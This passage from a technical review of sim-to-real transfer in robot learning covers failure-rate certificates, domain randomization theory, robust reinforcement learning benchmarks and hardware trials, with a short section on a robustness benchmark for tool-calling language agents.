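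The method assumes that the simulator exactly reproduces the real system's random behaviour, including the spread of starting conditions and parameters, and that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. An engineer can easily make the runs independent, but can still invalidate the guarantee by testing several policies and certifying the best one.

Suppose 20 policies each fail in 0.1 per cent of runs. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-run test, so if their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of policies, which here raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the need for a correction in simulations of a robot hand handling an egg of uncertain mass and friction.

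The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across robots. Payload, friction and delay vary from one simulated run to the next, but a real robot's motor delay may stay much the same throughout its service life. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every robot in a fleet of 1,000 falls once in a thousand runs, or that one robot falls on every run and the rest never fall.

### Situations the simulator cannot produce

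The first assumption, that the simulator is exact, is the one that fails in practice. Let D be the total variation distance between simulated and real runs, comparing whole runs from start to finish. Failure is one event, and its probability can differ by at most D, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D

After N clean runs, the bound on the real failure rate is therefore ln(1/δ)/N + D.

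Suppose the simulator cannot produce 2 per cent of real situations and is exact for the other 98 per cent. In the worst case, the policy fails in all of that 2 per cent. If 3,000 runs without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 0.1 per cent, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1 + 2, or about 2.1 per cent.

| Clean simulated runs | Bound on simulated failure rate | Bound on real failure rate |
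|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.098% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.010% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

Increasing the number of runs from 3,000 to 300,000 lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of runs lowers it below 2 per cent. If the policy copes with every unfamiliar situation, it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but simulation cannot show whether it copes with them.

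An engineer can instead keep the original claim and accept less confidence in it. Suppose D is 0.05 per cent and the claim is that the real robot fails in at most 0.1 per cent of runs. If the claim is false, the simulated failure rate must exceed 0.05 per cent, and the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is at most 22 per cent. Confidence therefore falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the engineer needs 6,000 clean runs to return to 95 per cent. If D is 0.1 per cent or more, no number of runs is enough. Vincent and colleagues derive formulas of this kind for several measures of performance, but the engineer has to supply the size of the shift.

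D compares whole runs, so it is harder to keep small than the simulation lemma's d, which compares single steps. Over 3,000 steps, a d of about 0.000007 can produce a D of 2 per cent.

Measuring the unfamiliar share requires real data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 2 per cent, the engineer has to observe about 150 independent real situations and establish that the simulator could have produced every one. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. An engineer with 3,000 real runs could instead get a certificate by counting the failures in them, without using a simulator.

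### Why training on random simulators can work

A certificate applies to a finished policy and doesn't explain why training on random simulators should produce a policy that suits the real system. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. Their basic model has M simulators, and training finds the policy with the highest average score across them. The robot then acts for H steps in the real system, scoring at most 1 per step.

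They bound the policy's shortfall, meaning the difference between its real score and the best real score that any policy could achieve. (They call this the sim-to-real gap, a term that usually means something else.) They assume that the real system is one of the M simulators, though nobody knows which. They also assume that a robot that acts well can get from any state to any other in at most T steps on average. The shortfall is then at most a constant times

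T √( M³ H log(MH) )

This grows more slowly than H, so the shortfall per step shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the shortfall grows only as a power of log H. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition, there are sets of simulators for which every policy has a shortfall at least proportional to √H.

The proof constructs a policy whose shortfall is at most C on every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average score, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls on all M simulators add up to at most MC. No shortfall is negative, because no policy beats the best policy for a given simulator, so no single shortfall exceeds MC. The proof bounds the shortfall on the real system only if that system is one of the M simulators, because otherwise the sum contains no term for it.

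The constructed policy needs memory. When the simulators differ clearly, it first tries actions whose results distinguish them, then eliminates the simulators that do not fit those results and follows the best policy for the one that remains. In the earlier example of a robot with two gaits, the robot always has good footing with gait A and always slips with gait B in one simulator, and the reverse is true in the other. A policy that picks its first gait at random, and switches permanently if that step slips, loses an average of half a point over the whole run. Any policy without memory loses 50 points in 100 steps, averaged over the two simulators.

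Suppose that the real gait A finds good footing 70 per cent of the time and gait B 30 per cent, which matches neither simulator. The policy that remembers its first step then settles on gait A with probability 0.7 and on gait B with probability 0.3, so its later steps succeed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for gait A alone. The shortfall is about 12 points after 100 steps and 1,200 after 10,000. It grows in proportion to H, whereas on either simulator it stays at half a point. In simulation, a gait that works once never slips later, so training cannot reward a policy for switching gaits after it has settled on one.

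With continuous ranges of payload or friction, there are infinitely many simulators, so a factor of M would make the bound infinite. Chen and colleagues replace M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability that a random draw lands close to the real system, and add a small term for the remaining difference. Suppose a draw counts as close if every parameter is within 5 per cent of its range on either side of the true value. One draw in 1,000 is then close with three parameters, and one in ten billion with ten. Doubling the width of all ten ranges while keeping the same absolute tolerance makes close draws another 1,024 times rarer. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real system but weaken the bound. If no simulator is close to the real system, ν is zero and there is no bound.

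Even the bound for a finite set is more useful for its trend than for its numerical value. With 100 simulators, a T of 10 steps and a constant of 1 (the theorem does not specify one), the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the robot has taken about 2.6 billion steps, or 20 months of walking at 50 steps a second.

The assumption about T also excludes any robot that cannot get up after a fall. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the shortfall can be proportional to H, which is as bad as possible. Their theory therefore suits tasks where the robot can recover from its mistakes, and it does not bound the probability of a fall that ends the run.

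### Fitting the randomization to real data

If uniform ranges rarely produce a simulator close to the real system, an engineer with some real data can concentrate the draws on parameters that fit the data. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse this approach in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*. The engineer records transitions from the real system, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A program then finds the normal distribution over simulator parameters that makes the recorded transitions most likely, and draws the training simulators from it.

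They prove that the fitted distribution narrows onto the true parameters as the dataset grows, under these conditions:

- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the real system exactly.
- The recorded transitions are independent draws.
- The probability density of each transition has an upper limit and varies continuously with the parameters.
- The program searches only a bounded region of parameters.
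- Every recorded transition has at least a fixed positive probability density under every distribution in the search. (A weaker version of this condition is also enough.)
- No other distribution over the parameters reproduces the real transitions.

The last condition can fail in simple cases. If a cart's motion depends only on the ratio of motor force to mass, a strong motor on a heavy cart can give the same data as a weak motor on a light one. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

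Under these conditions, the estimate converges in probability, meaning large errors become less and less likely. Fickinger and colleagues add a smoothness condition and prove almost sure convergence, meaning that with probability 1 the estimate eventually gets as close as desired to the true value and stays there.

The gain over uniform ranges follows from Chen and colleagues' argument. If the fitted distribution gives the true simulator a probability of at least α, the shortfall is at most C/α instead of MC. With 100 simulators and an α of one half, this is 2C instead of 100C. The first version of the paper concluded that fitting can tighten the bounds for uniform ranges by a factor of up to order M, but the revised version omits this comparison. The gain requires a large enough dataset, and the convergence theorems do not give a minimum size.

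Fickinger and colleagues also tested the fitting step on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses, the largest of which was 167.09 kg. With 20 recorded trajectories, the existing method DROPO estimated that mass at 173.20 kg. Their variant, which adds a reward for keeping the distribution wide, estimated 168.49 kg. With 40 trajectories, DROPO's overall error fell from 6.19 to 3.35, but the variant's rose from 1.44 to 2.28. An estimate that converges in the long run can therefore still get worse when more data is added. The target was itself a simulator, so the experiment met the condition that some simulator setting reproduces the target.

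When no simulator setting reproduces the real system, the bound has an additional penalty based on the total variation distance between the fitted mixture of simulators and the real system. More data reduces this penalty only to the level set by the best approximation that the family of simulators allows. If the simulator for the two-legged robot Bolt has no parameter for joint friction, the fitting program might compensate by making the legs heavier. The simulator could then match the recorded steps and still be wrong at other speeds.

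Matching the real dynamics exactly may not be the best aim when some of the gap between simulation and reality is irreducible. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites the argument, from work on a method called AdaptSim, that adapting the simulator to the task can then work better.

### Policies that look better than they are

Training on a finite sample of simulators introduces another error, even if the real system comes from the same distribution. A policy can score well partly because the sample happens to suit it. Picking the policy with the highest score favours such policies, so the winning score is, on average, higher than the policy's average score across the whole distribution. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimization bias.

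Let Ĵ(π) be a policy's average score on n sampled simulators and J(π) its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

E[ max over π of Ĵ(π) ] − max over π of J(π)

Averaged over many random samples of simulators, the top score is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. This is because the top score on any sample is at least as high as the truly best policy's score on that sample, and that policy's scores average out to its true value.

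For example, suppose 20 policies each succeed in 90 per cent of simulators, and an engineer tests each on its own random sample of 50. The best of the 20 results will average about 97 per cent, although the policies are equally good. With 5,000 simulators per policy, it will average just under 91 per cent. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, a person in a catapult doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus, and must set the spring to fly as low as possible on average. When the setting was optimized over 30 random draws of the planet, the estimated average height was about 0.9 metres below the lowest average that any setting could actually achieve.

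An engineer can get an unbiased score by testing the chosen policy on fresh simulators, as the zero-failure bound also requires. This corrects the score but doesn't improve the policy. Muratore and colleagues therefore built a training method, SPOTA, that keeps adding simulators until the policy is good enough. SPOTA trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators, then trains several reference policies on new samples, starting each from the candidate. It compares the candidate with each reference on that reference's own simulators. A small gap in performance means that further training on new samples would not have helped much. SPOTA computes an upper confidence limit on the average gap and stops once this limit is below the engineer's chosen threshold.

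If training gets stuck and produces poor reference policies, comparing the candidate with them makes it look better than it is. The result also applies only to simulators from the same distribution. When Muratore and colleagues ran their policies on a real cart balancing a pole, every policy lost more performance than on their other machine, a plate that balances a ball. They blamed effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on the cart's plastic gear.

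### Errors that every simulator shares

None of these results gives a failure rate for an unmodelled mechanism. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the training distribution covers the target, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine. They add that no existing method could estimate how well a policy transfers to a system from an unknown distribution.

Some researchers use the disagreement between simulators as a substitute for their distance from reality. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from a bound on the real cost, such as the expected number of collisions:

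real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × W

Here L measures how sharply the future cost can change between nearby states. W is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states, which measures how far apart they are physically. Unlike total variation distance, W stays small when a simulated foot lands a millimetre from where the real one does.

In their paper on SPiDR, As and colleagues note that estimating L and W takes data from the real system. SPiDR instead runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state and measures how much their predictions vary. It multiplies this variance by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost during training, which makes the policy avoid states where the simulators disagree. As and colleagues prove that if the mismatch with reality is bounded, a suitable λ makes the penalty large enough.

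The variance penalty can protect the robot when friction matters a great deal and its value is unknown. It doesn't help with play in the gears if every simulator treats the gears as perfectly tight. In a state where the simulators otherwise agree, the variance across them is zero, so the penalty is zero for any value of λ.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows for arbitrary changes in the dynamics by pairing the policy with a rule that stops the robot when it leaves the conditions of its training. The proofs bound how often the rule stops the robot in training and how much performance the robot loses before it stops in the new environment. This suits a robot arm that can safely freeze in place, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall.

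## Simulated tests outside the training range

Researchers can test a policy outside its uncertainty set without a robot by training it on one range of simulated conditions and running it on another. They choose both ranges, so they know how far apart the two are. As the test conditions move further from the training range, policies that estimate the system's parameters while running lose performance more slowly than policies trained for the worst conditions in a fixed set. However, several papers on robust training use the same benchmark tasks, which score policies only inside the set. Tests outside the set also cover only the differences that researchers thought to include.

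### Beyond the edge of the declared set

*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) combines robust training with system identification in a method called SIRSA. At the start of each run, the policy receives a declared uncertainty set, with a centre and a half-width for each unknown parameter. Four neural networks then estimate the parameters from the robot's latest movements. The mean of their estimates becomes the new centre, and the standard deviation becomes the new half-width. The set therefore narrows for parameters the networks can identify and stays wide for the rest. Training maximizes the policy's average score over the worst-scoring fraction α of conditions in the set. This is the average over the whole set when α is 1, and it approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

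Some parameters take too long to identify. In one task, a simulated robot arm must insert a peg into one of two boxes but has time to try only one. The nearer box has a small hole, while the farther one accepts any peg. After a few movements, the policy can identify how strongly the arm responds to commands, but it cannot identify the peg's size without trying a hole. A good policy corrects for how strongly the arm responds and goes to the farther box if the peg might be large.

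Xie and colleagues first tested the policies on 20 new sets that contained the true conditions, and recorded the lowest score over 50 random draws from each. SIRSA's lowest scores averaged 83 on the peg task. A version that identifies the parameters but trains for average performance scored 74, and a robust policy that never updates the declared set scored 71.

They then declared sets that excluded the true parameter values. Every true value lay 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2 half-widths from the centre of the set, where 1 is the edge. For Solo-8, the four-legged robot from the first section, a 300-gram camera would be 1.13 half-widths from the centre of the payload range. At 2 half-widths, the payload could be 625 grams, the friction coefficient could be 0.125, which is about as slippery as ice, and the motor delay could be 22.5 milliseconds, which is longer than the time between commands.

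The robust policies that kept the declared set tended to lose performance fastest as the true conditions moved further outside the training range. Xie and colleagues found that SIRSA and the identification-only version lost performance more slowly because they could identify conditions outside their initial set.

This result concerns average scores, although the method aims at the worst case. Three parameters, each either too high or too low, give eight combinations at any given distance. A policy that scored 4,000 on seven of them and zero on the eighth would still average 3,500.

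A condition outside the declared set can still fall within the policy's training range, because Xie and colleagues trained on many sets spread over a wider range. A joint's failure probability always falls within the training range, since training covered all values from 0 to 1. The test may therefore measure how well a policy recovers from a wrong description of familiar conditions, which is easier than coping with new ones.

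Identification also works only for parameters the networks have learned to estimate, so an unmodelled mechanism such as joint friction can still make its estimates wrong.

### Tests much further out

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, had already tested policies much farther outside the training range. For each of nine simulated tasks, they picked three values of one parameter for training and three others for testing. The simulated robot trained in a single nominal simulator, but after each action the algorithm computed what would have happened under each of the three training values and learned from the worst outcome.

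The table converts six of their tests to the half-widths that Xie and colleagues used.

| Task and parameter | Training values | Test values | Distance from centre, in half-widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, calf length | 0.32 to 0.34 m | 0.4 to 0.5 m | 7 to 17 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 to 0.25 m | 0.35 to 0.4 m | 9 to 13 |
| Acrobot, length of first pole | 1.0 to 1.05 m | 1.15 to 1.25 m | 5 to 9 |
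| Pendulum, ball mass | 1.0 to 1.2 kg | 1.5 to 1.7 kg | 4 to 6 |
| Cheetah, torso length | 0.4 to 0.5 m | 0.3 to 0.35 m | 2 to 3 |
| Cartpole balance, pole length | 0.5 to 2.1 m | 2.0 to 2.3 m | 0.9 to 1.25 |

The largest distances from the training range are partly due to very narrow training sets. Even so, the walker's thighs in the test were 40 to 60 per cent longer than the longest in training.

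The policy with worst-case training earned a higher average reward than the ordinary policy in all nine tasks, even when the ordinary policy was given three times as much training. On the pendulum and the cartpole, it also beat domain randomization over the same three values. These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues, who compared robust policies with adaptive ones, because worst-case training can perform better than ordinary training outside the set it trained on and still perform worse than a policy that identifies the system as it runs.

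Mankowitz and colleagues also changed the training values. On the pendulum, performance improved as they raised the highest training value from 1.2 towards the test values of 1.5 to 1.7. On the cartpole, performance dropped when they lengthened the longest training pole to 3.5 metres, beyond the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, although it stayed well above that of the ordinary policy. They suggest that the policy had become robust to poles quite unlike those in the test. The training range now included every test length, but the policy had trained on only three lengths, none of them close to the test lengths.

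### The price of a wide set

Widening a set that may be too narrow can lower a policy's score. Xie and colleagues measured this effect on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner scored on speed. They tested policies over the full range of torso mass, joint friction and joint failure. EPOpt, which trains one policy on the worst-scoring fraction of all the training conditions, scored 1516. SIRSA scored 4281, about the same as a policy that knew the true parameters (4203).

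Other robust methods did much better than EPOpt on the same range, so the width of the set alone does not explain EPOpt's low score. WCPG, which also trains on the full range but estimates the spread of future scores, reached 3598. A version of EPOpt trained on many smaller sets reached 3360.

Excessive caution doesn't explain it either. Xie and colleagues reported each method at its best value of α, and on Half-Cheetah EPOpt did best at 1, where it gives no extra weight to bad conditions and is effectively domain randomization. Making EPOpt more cautious by lowering α to 0.25 cut its average score on the 20 smaller test sets from 2718 to 1478. At 0.25 it also scored zero on the peg task, which means the arm never inserted the peg.

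In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) varied the width of the set of simulator parameters and kept the training method the same. Their method, M2TD3, trains a policy against an adversary that adjusts these parameters to lower the policy's estimated score. The adversary keeps five candidate settings in case one gets stuck on a condition that is only locally the worst. In one test on an inverted pendulum, the policy's worst-case score was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one.

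| Task | Width of set | Worst-case score, M2TD3 | Worst-case score, domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Narrow | 5270 | 6760 |
| Half-Cheetah | Wide | 3140 | 3190 |
| Hopper | Narrow | 2880 | 3420 |
| Hopper | Wide | 621 | 528 |

Some of the drop from narrow to wide sets is unavoidable because wider sets include harder conditions. Domain randomization had the better worst-case performance on both narrow sets, even though it trains only for the average. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little across a set, raising the average also raises the minimum, while training against an adversary can settle on a poor policy. On most of their wider sets, M2TD3 or a softer variant of it had the better worst-case performance.

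### Conditions that no policy can handle

An adversary that can choose from too wide a set of tasks picks impossible ones. Lanier and colleagues showed how this affects training in a simple game called Lava World.

A player stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for a hidden goal. The player loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into the lava loses 15 points and ends the game. An adversary chooses where to hide the goal and may put it in the lava, out of safe reach. In worst-case training, the player learned to jump into the lava at once, because losing 15 points is better than losing 20 by searching. The player then did the same when the goal was on the platform, even though a player who knew its location would lose at most 10 points.

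Domain randomization produced the same behaviour because most of the possible hiding places were in the lava. Training for average performance therefore helps only if impossible conditions are rare enough.

Lanier and colleagues found the same problem with three simulated robots that had to run, hop or walk while random forces pushed them. The adversary could choose pushes so strong that progress was almost impossible, and worst-case training failed on all three robots. Their own method, which penalizes the adversary for creating impossible conditions, produced policies that performed better in the worst of the possible conditions.

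Finding which conditions are possible takes a lot of computing. To score the policies fairly, Lanier and colleagues trained seven new policies on each of 121 settings of the pushing force, or 847 policies per robot. They counted a setting as possible if the policies trained on it reached a chosen average score. With ten uncertain parameters instead of two, an equally fine grid would have about 26 billion settings. Excluding the impossible settings also narrows the guarantee, and a real robot may still receive a push that no policy could withstand.

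### Benchmarks that stay inside the set

Tanabe and colleagues explicitly assume that the real system matches some setting in the uncertainty set, and they test only on simulators within that set. They test 10 equally spaced values across each parameter's range, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 simulators for one, two or three parameters. They run the policy 30 times on each simulator, average the results, and report the lowest average as the worst-case score.

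*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. It has six simulated robots, with ranges based on those of Tanabe and colleagues. The published worst-case scores come from testing policies on an evenly spaced grid over the same ranges used in training, but the grid function accepts any ranges, so a user could train on a narrow range and test on a wider one.

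A grid can also miss failures between its points. For example, one of the suite's ranges for ground friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0. If 10 values were equally spaced across it, only two would fall within Solo-8's friction range of 0.5 to 1.25.

One comparison in the suite tests policies on a kind of change they did not train for. NR-MDP trains a policy while an adversary interferes with the policy's motor commands, but the suite scores it on changes in mass and friction. On all five robots that Zouitine and colleagues tested, its worst-case score was lower than that of a policy with no robust training. Several of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, but training against disturbed commands gave no visible protection against changes in mass and friction.

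### The spread between training runs

Two policies trained by the same method can have very different worst cases, because training starts from random network weights and uses random trial runs. A number called the seed determines both. Zouitine and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds. On their scale, 0 is the worst-case score of a policy trained only on the nominal simulator, and 1 is the score of M2TD3.

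| Robot | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.0 ± 0.27 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 1.0 ± 0.16 |
| Hopper | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 1.0 ± 0.65 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 ± 4.1 | 1.0 ± 3.32 |
| Walker | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 1.0 ± 0.63 |
| Average | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.0 ± 1.01 |

Domain randomization's headline score is 0.52 ± 1.16, with a spread more than twice the score itself. Most of that spread comes from HumanoidStandup, a task in which a simulated person has to get up off the floor. Without that task, the average spread would be 0.43.

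M2TD3 leads domain randomization by almost the same margin on HumanoidStandup (0.96) and Ant (0.94). If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead on HumanoidStandup is about half its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two averages of ten runs), while the lead on Ant is more than nine times its standard error. Zouitine and colleagues themselves warn that the variation often prevents statistical conclusions.

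*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) reports results for each random seed. Its method, IWOCS, searches the set of simulators for the one on which the current policy does worst, trains a new policy for that simulator, combines it with the earlier ones, and repeats. On a version of HumanoidStandup with two uncertain parameters, all ten runs began with a worst-case score of 56,700. Six improved to between 68,800 and 74,600, and the other four stayed at 56,700.

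An engineer deploys one trained policy, and the average over ten training seeds is weak evidence of that policy's worst case. The engineer therefore has to test the policy that will run on the robot. Choosing the best of ten policies introduces the selection bias described in the previous section, unless the engineer then tests the chosen policy on new runs.

### Language agents that call tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside robotics, tests language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. It applies 22 types of disturbance to 199 tasks and keeps an entire category of failure out of training. The ICML conference lists the same work as *When Simulation Lies* and the benchmark as RobustBench-TC.

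Four types alter the text the model reads, for example by adding typos to the request. Six add misleading tools, such as a duplicate with the same name. Another six change the names or descriptions the model uses to choose between tools. The last six replace the result of the model's first call with a runtime error, such as a timeout or a rejected login.

Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent with altered text, roughly 40 per cent with misleading names and descriptions, and roughly 30 per cent with runtime errors. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on examples containing the 16 types of disturbance other than runtime errors. They expected no improvement on runtime errors, but the new model recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy that a similar earlier model, trained on undisturbed examples, had lost to them. It recovered about the same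 share for misleading names and descriptions, which its training had included. Its accuracy on undisturbed tasks was statistically indistinguishable from that of the earlier model.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more likely to retry after an error. The benchmark gives full marks to a model that calls the correct tool again. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but a real service that has rejected a login will usually reject the same login again. About 73 per cent of the gap remained.

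### The tester chooses the difference

In all of these experiments, researchers chose how the test conditions would differ from training, and that choice can affect which method performs best. Mankowitz and colleagues note that researchers commonly pick both the training set and the test conditions by hand. In their main experiments, they always used the simulator with the smallest change as the nominal one, to highlight how well robust policies cope with larger changes. When they used the middle or largest training value for the cartpole instead, the ordinary policy did about as well as the robust ones. On the pendulum, where the middle value was still far from the test values, the robust policy still did clearly better.

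Zhou and colleagues made the choice of disturbances less arbitrary by linking each one to a documented software fault or a peer-reviewed study. These sources show that such faults happen, but not how often. The benchmark produces a runtime error on the first call of every affected task, which makes models easy to compare but does not reflect how often real services fail. Calculating a deployed agent's failure rate from its scores would require measuring how often each fault occurs in use.

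The robot experiments are also limited because they change only quantities that the simulator already represents, such as masses, lengths, friction and forces. A researcher could also leave a mechanism out of the training simulator and include it in the test simulator. Bolt, the two-legged robot, collapsed because its simulator lacked an accurate model of joint friction. Such a test could have exposed the problem before anyone switched the robot on, but an engineer who had thought to test for joint friction would probably have added it to the training simulator too.

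## Domain randomization on physical robots

A physical robot differs from its simulator in ways that nobody chose, so hardware trials can expose errors that two simulators would share. Policies trained with domain randomization have pushed objects, turned a Rubik's cube and walked on real machines without further training on hardware. But in experiments that isolate its effect, randomization did not make up for a poor motor model or a badly designed controller. Limits measured in simulation were also sometimes far too optimistic, as with a four-legged robot that could carry 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg in reality.

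### From finding objects to pushing them

The first successes were in vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated images. They randomized the textures, lighting and camera position, and didn't try to make the images realistic. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, a real image would be just one more variation.

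On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm using their estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Accuracy depended on the type of variety in the training images. When Tobin and colleagues left out clutter, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

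In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied domain randomization to the simulator's physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its default value), the puck's friction and the time between actions.

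| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Without memory, randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory, not randomized | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two policies without memory, which differ only in randomization. The policy trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in none of 10. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 500 experiments. Adding memory improved performance further, as the theory of Chen and colleagues would suggest.

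Peng and colleagues then retrained the policy with memory, leaving out one kind of randomization each time. Success on the robot was 89 per cent with full randomization, 64 per cent with fixed arm masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with fixed timing, and 25 per cent without sensor noise. Timing and sensing therefore mattered more than mass, although mass is among the parameters engineers most often randomize.

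They also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the policy still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials. The simulator had a range for friction but no parameter for a bag that changes shape, so in this case the policy worked on a real system outside its uncertainty set.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one turn, or completed 50 turns. The median was 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand. The ten real trials ranged from 1 to 50 turns.

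They also trained policies with parts of the randomization missing and ran each policy ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies so that any wear on the hand would affect them all.

| Training simulator | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| No added effects | 2 |
| None of these | 0 |

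The "added effects" were rough imitations of things the basic simulator omitted, such as play in the motors, delayed commands, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block. Leaving them out did as much harm as holding every mass and friction coefficient constant. Much of the benefit credited to randomization therefore came from adding mechanisms to the simulator. Someone had to think of each mechanism, and nobody had thought of the screw holes in the hand, where the edge of the block sometimes got stuck.

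The variety was expensive. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with all of it.

A year later, OpenAI used the same type of hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, or ADR, which starts from a single simulator and widens the randomization ranges as the policy improves. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8).

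Using the best policy, the hand attempted a sequence of 26 face rotations, the most that any scrambled cube requires, ten times. It completed the sequence in two trials. In six it got at least halfway, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 rotations. These success rates of 20 and 60 per cent are imprecise because there were only ten trials, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for completing the full sequence runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished.

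The researchers also returned to the block from 2018, again with a maximum of 50 turns.

| Policy | Average turns in simulation | Average turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

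The 2018 policy had not changed, but its score on the real hand fell by almost four fifths. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in both the physical setup and the simulator in the meantime. The manually set ranges had suited the old setup, and nobody had adjusted them for the new one. The new policy trained on those ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than the ADR policy with the same training time, but completed only a fifth as many turns on the real hand.

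ADR widens its ranges gradually, which partly explains why its results differ from those of the simulated experiments in which wider sets lowered performance. When the researchers trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to learn.

### A motor effect that no range covered

Randomization did not make up for a simulator's poor model of the motors. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained policies for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The real robot fell immediately when it ran a policy trained in a standard physics simulator.

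The simulator had two main faults. It gave the policy information about every movement instantly, whereas on the robot this information was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds old. It also treated the motors as ideal, with torque rising in proportion to current, but in a real motor torque levels off at high currents. With this motor model, the same controller that worked in simulation often left the real robot unable to lift its feet.

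Varying the simulated mass or friction cannot reproduce this effect. Suppose the simulated motor produces 1 newton metre of torque at 10 amps and 4 at 40 amps, while the real motor produces 1 and 2.8 at the same currents. At 40 amps, the real leg accelerates 30 per cent less than the simulated one. Making the simulated leg 43 per cent heavier corrects this, but the leg then accelerates 30 per cent too slowly at 10 amps, where the simulation was accurate. Reducing the motor's strength to 70 per cent causes the same error. Adding enough joint friction to remove 1.2 newton metres at 40 amps would stop the leg from moving at 10 amps.

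Domain randomization usually draws a mass at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. A wide range therefore includes one mass that makes the simulator accurate at low motor current and another that makes it accurate at high current, but no single mass that does both. A rectangular uncertainty set would cover this leg, because the adversary could increase the mass when the current was high and leave it unchanged otherwise, but the set would also include many robots that could not exist.

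Tan and colleagues replaced the motor model with one that levels off and added the measured delays. They then compared three groups of 100 policies, all trained to trot: one group in the original simulator, one in the original simulator with random pushes, and one in the corrected simulator with random pushes. They took the three policies with the best simulated scores from each group and ran each three times on the robot. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the group from the corrected simulator did about as well on the robot. Policies trained without either the motor model or the delays did not work on the robot.

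*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* cites this work as evidence that randomizing the dynamics was not enough by itself. The evidence is slightly indirect, because the group that failed had trained with random pushes instead of random masses and friction. Tan and colleagues report that the two techniques had similar effects and treat them as one.

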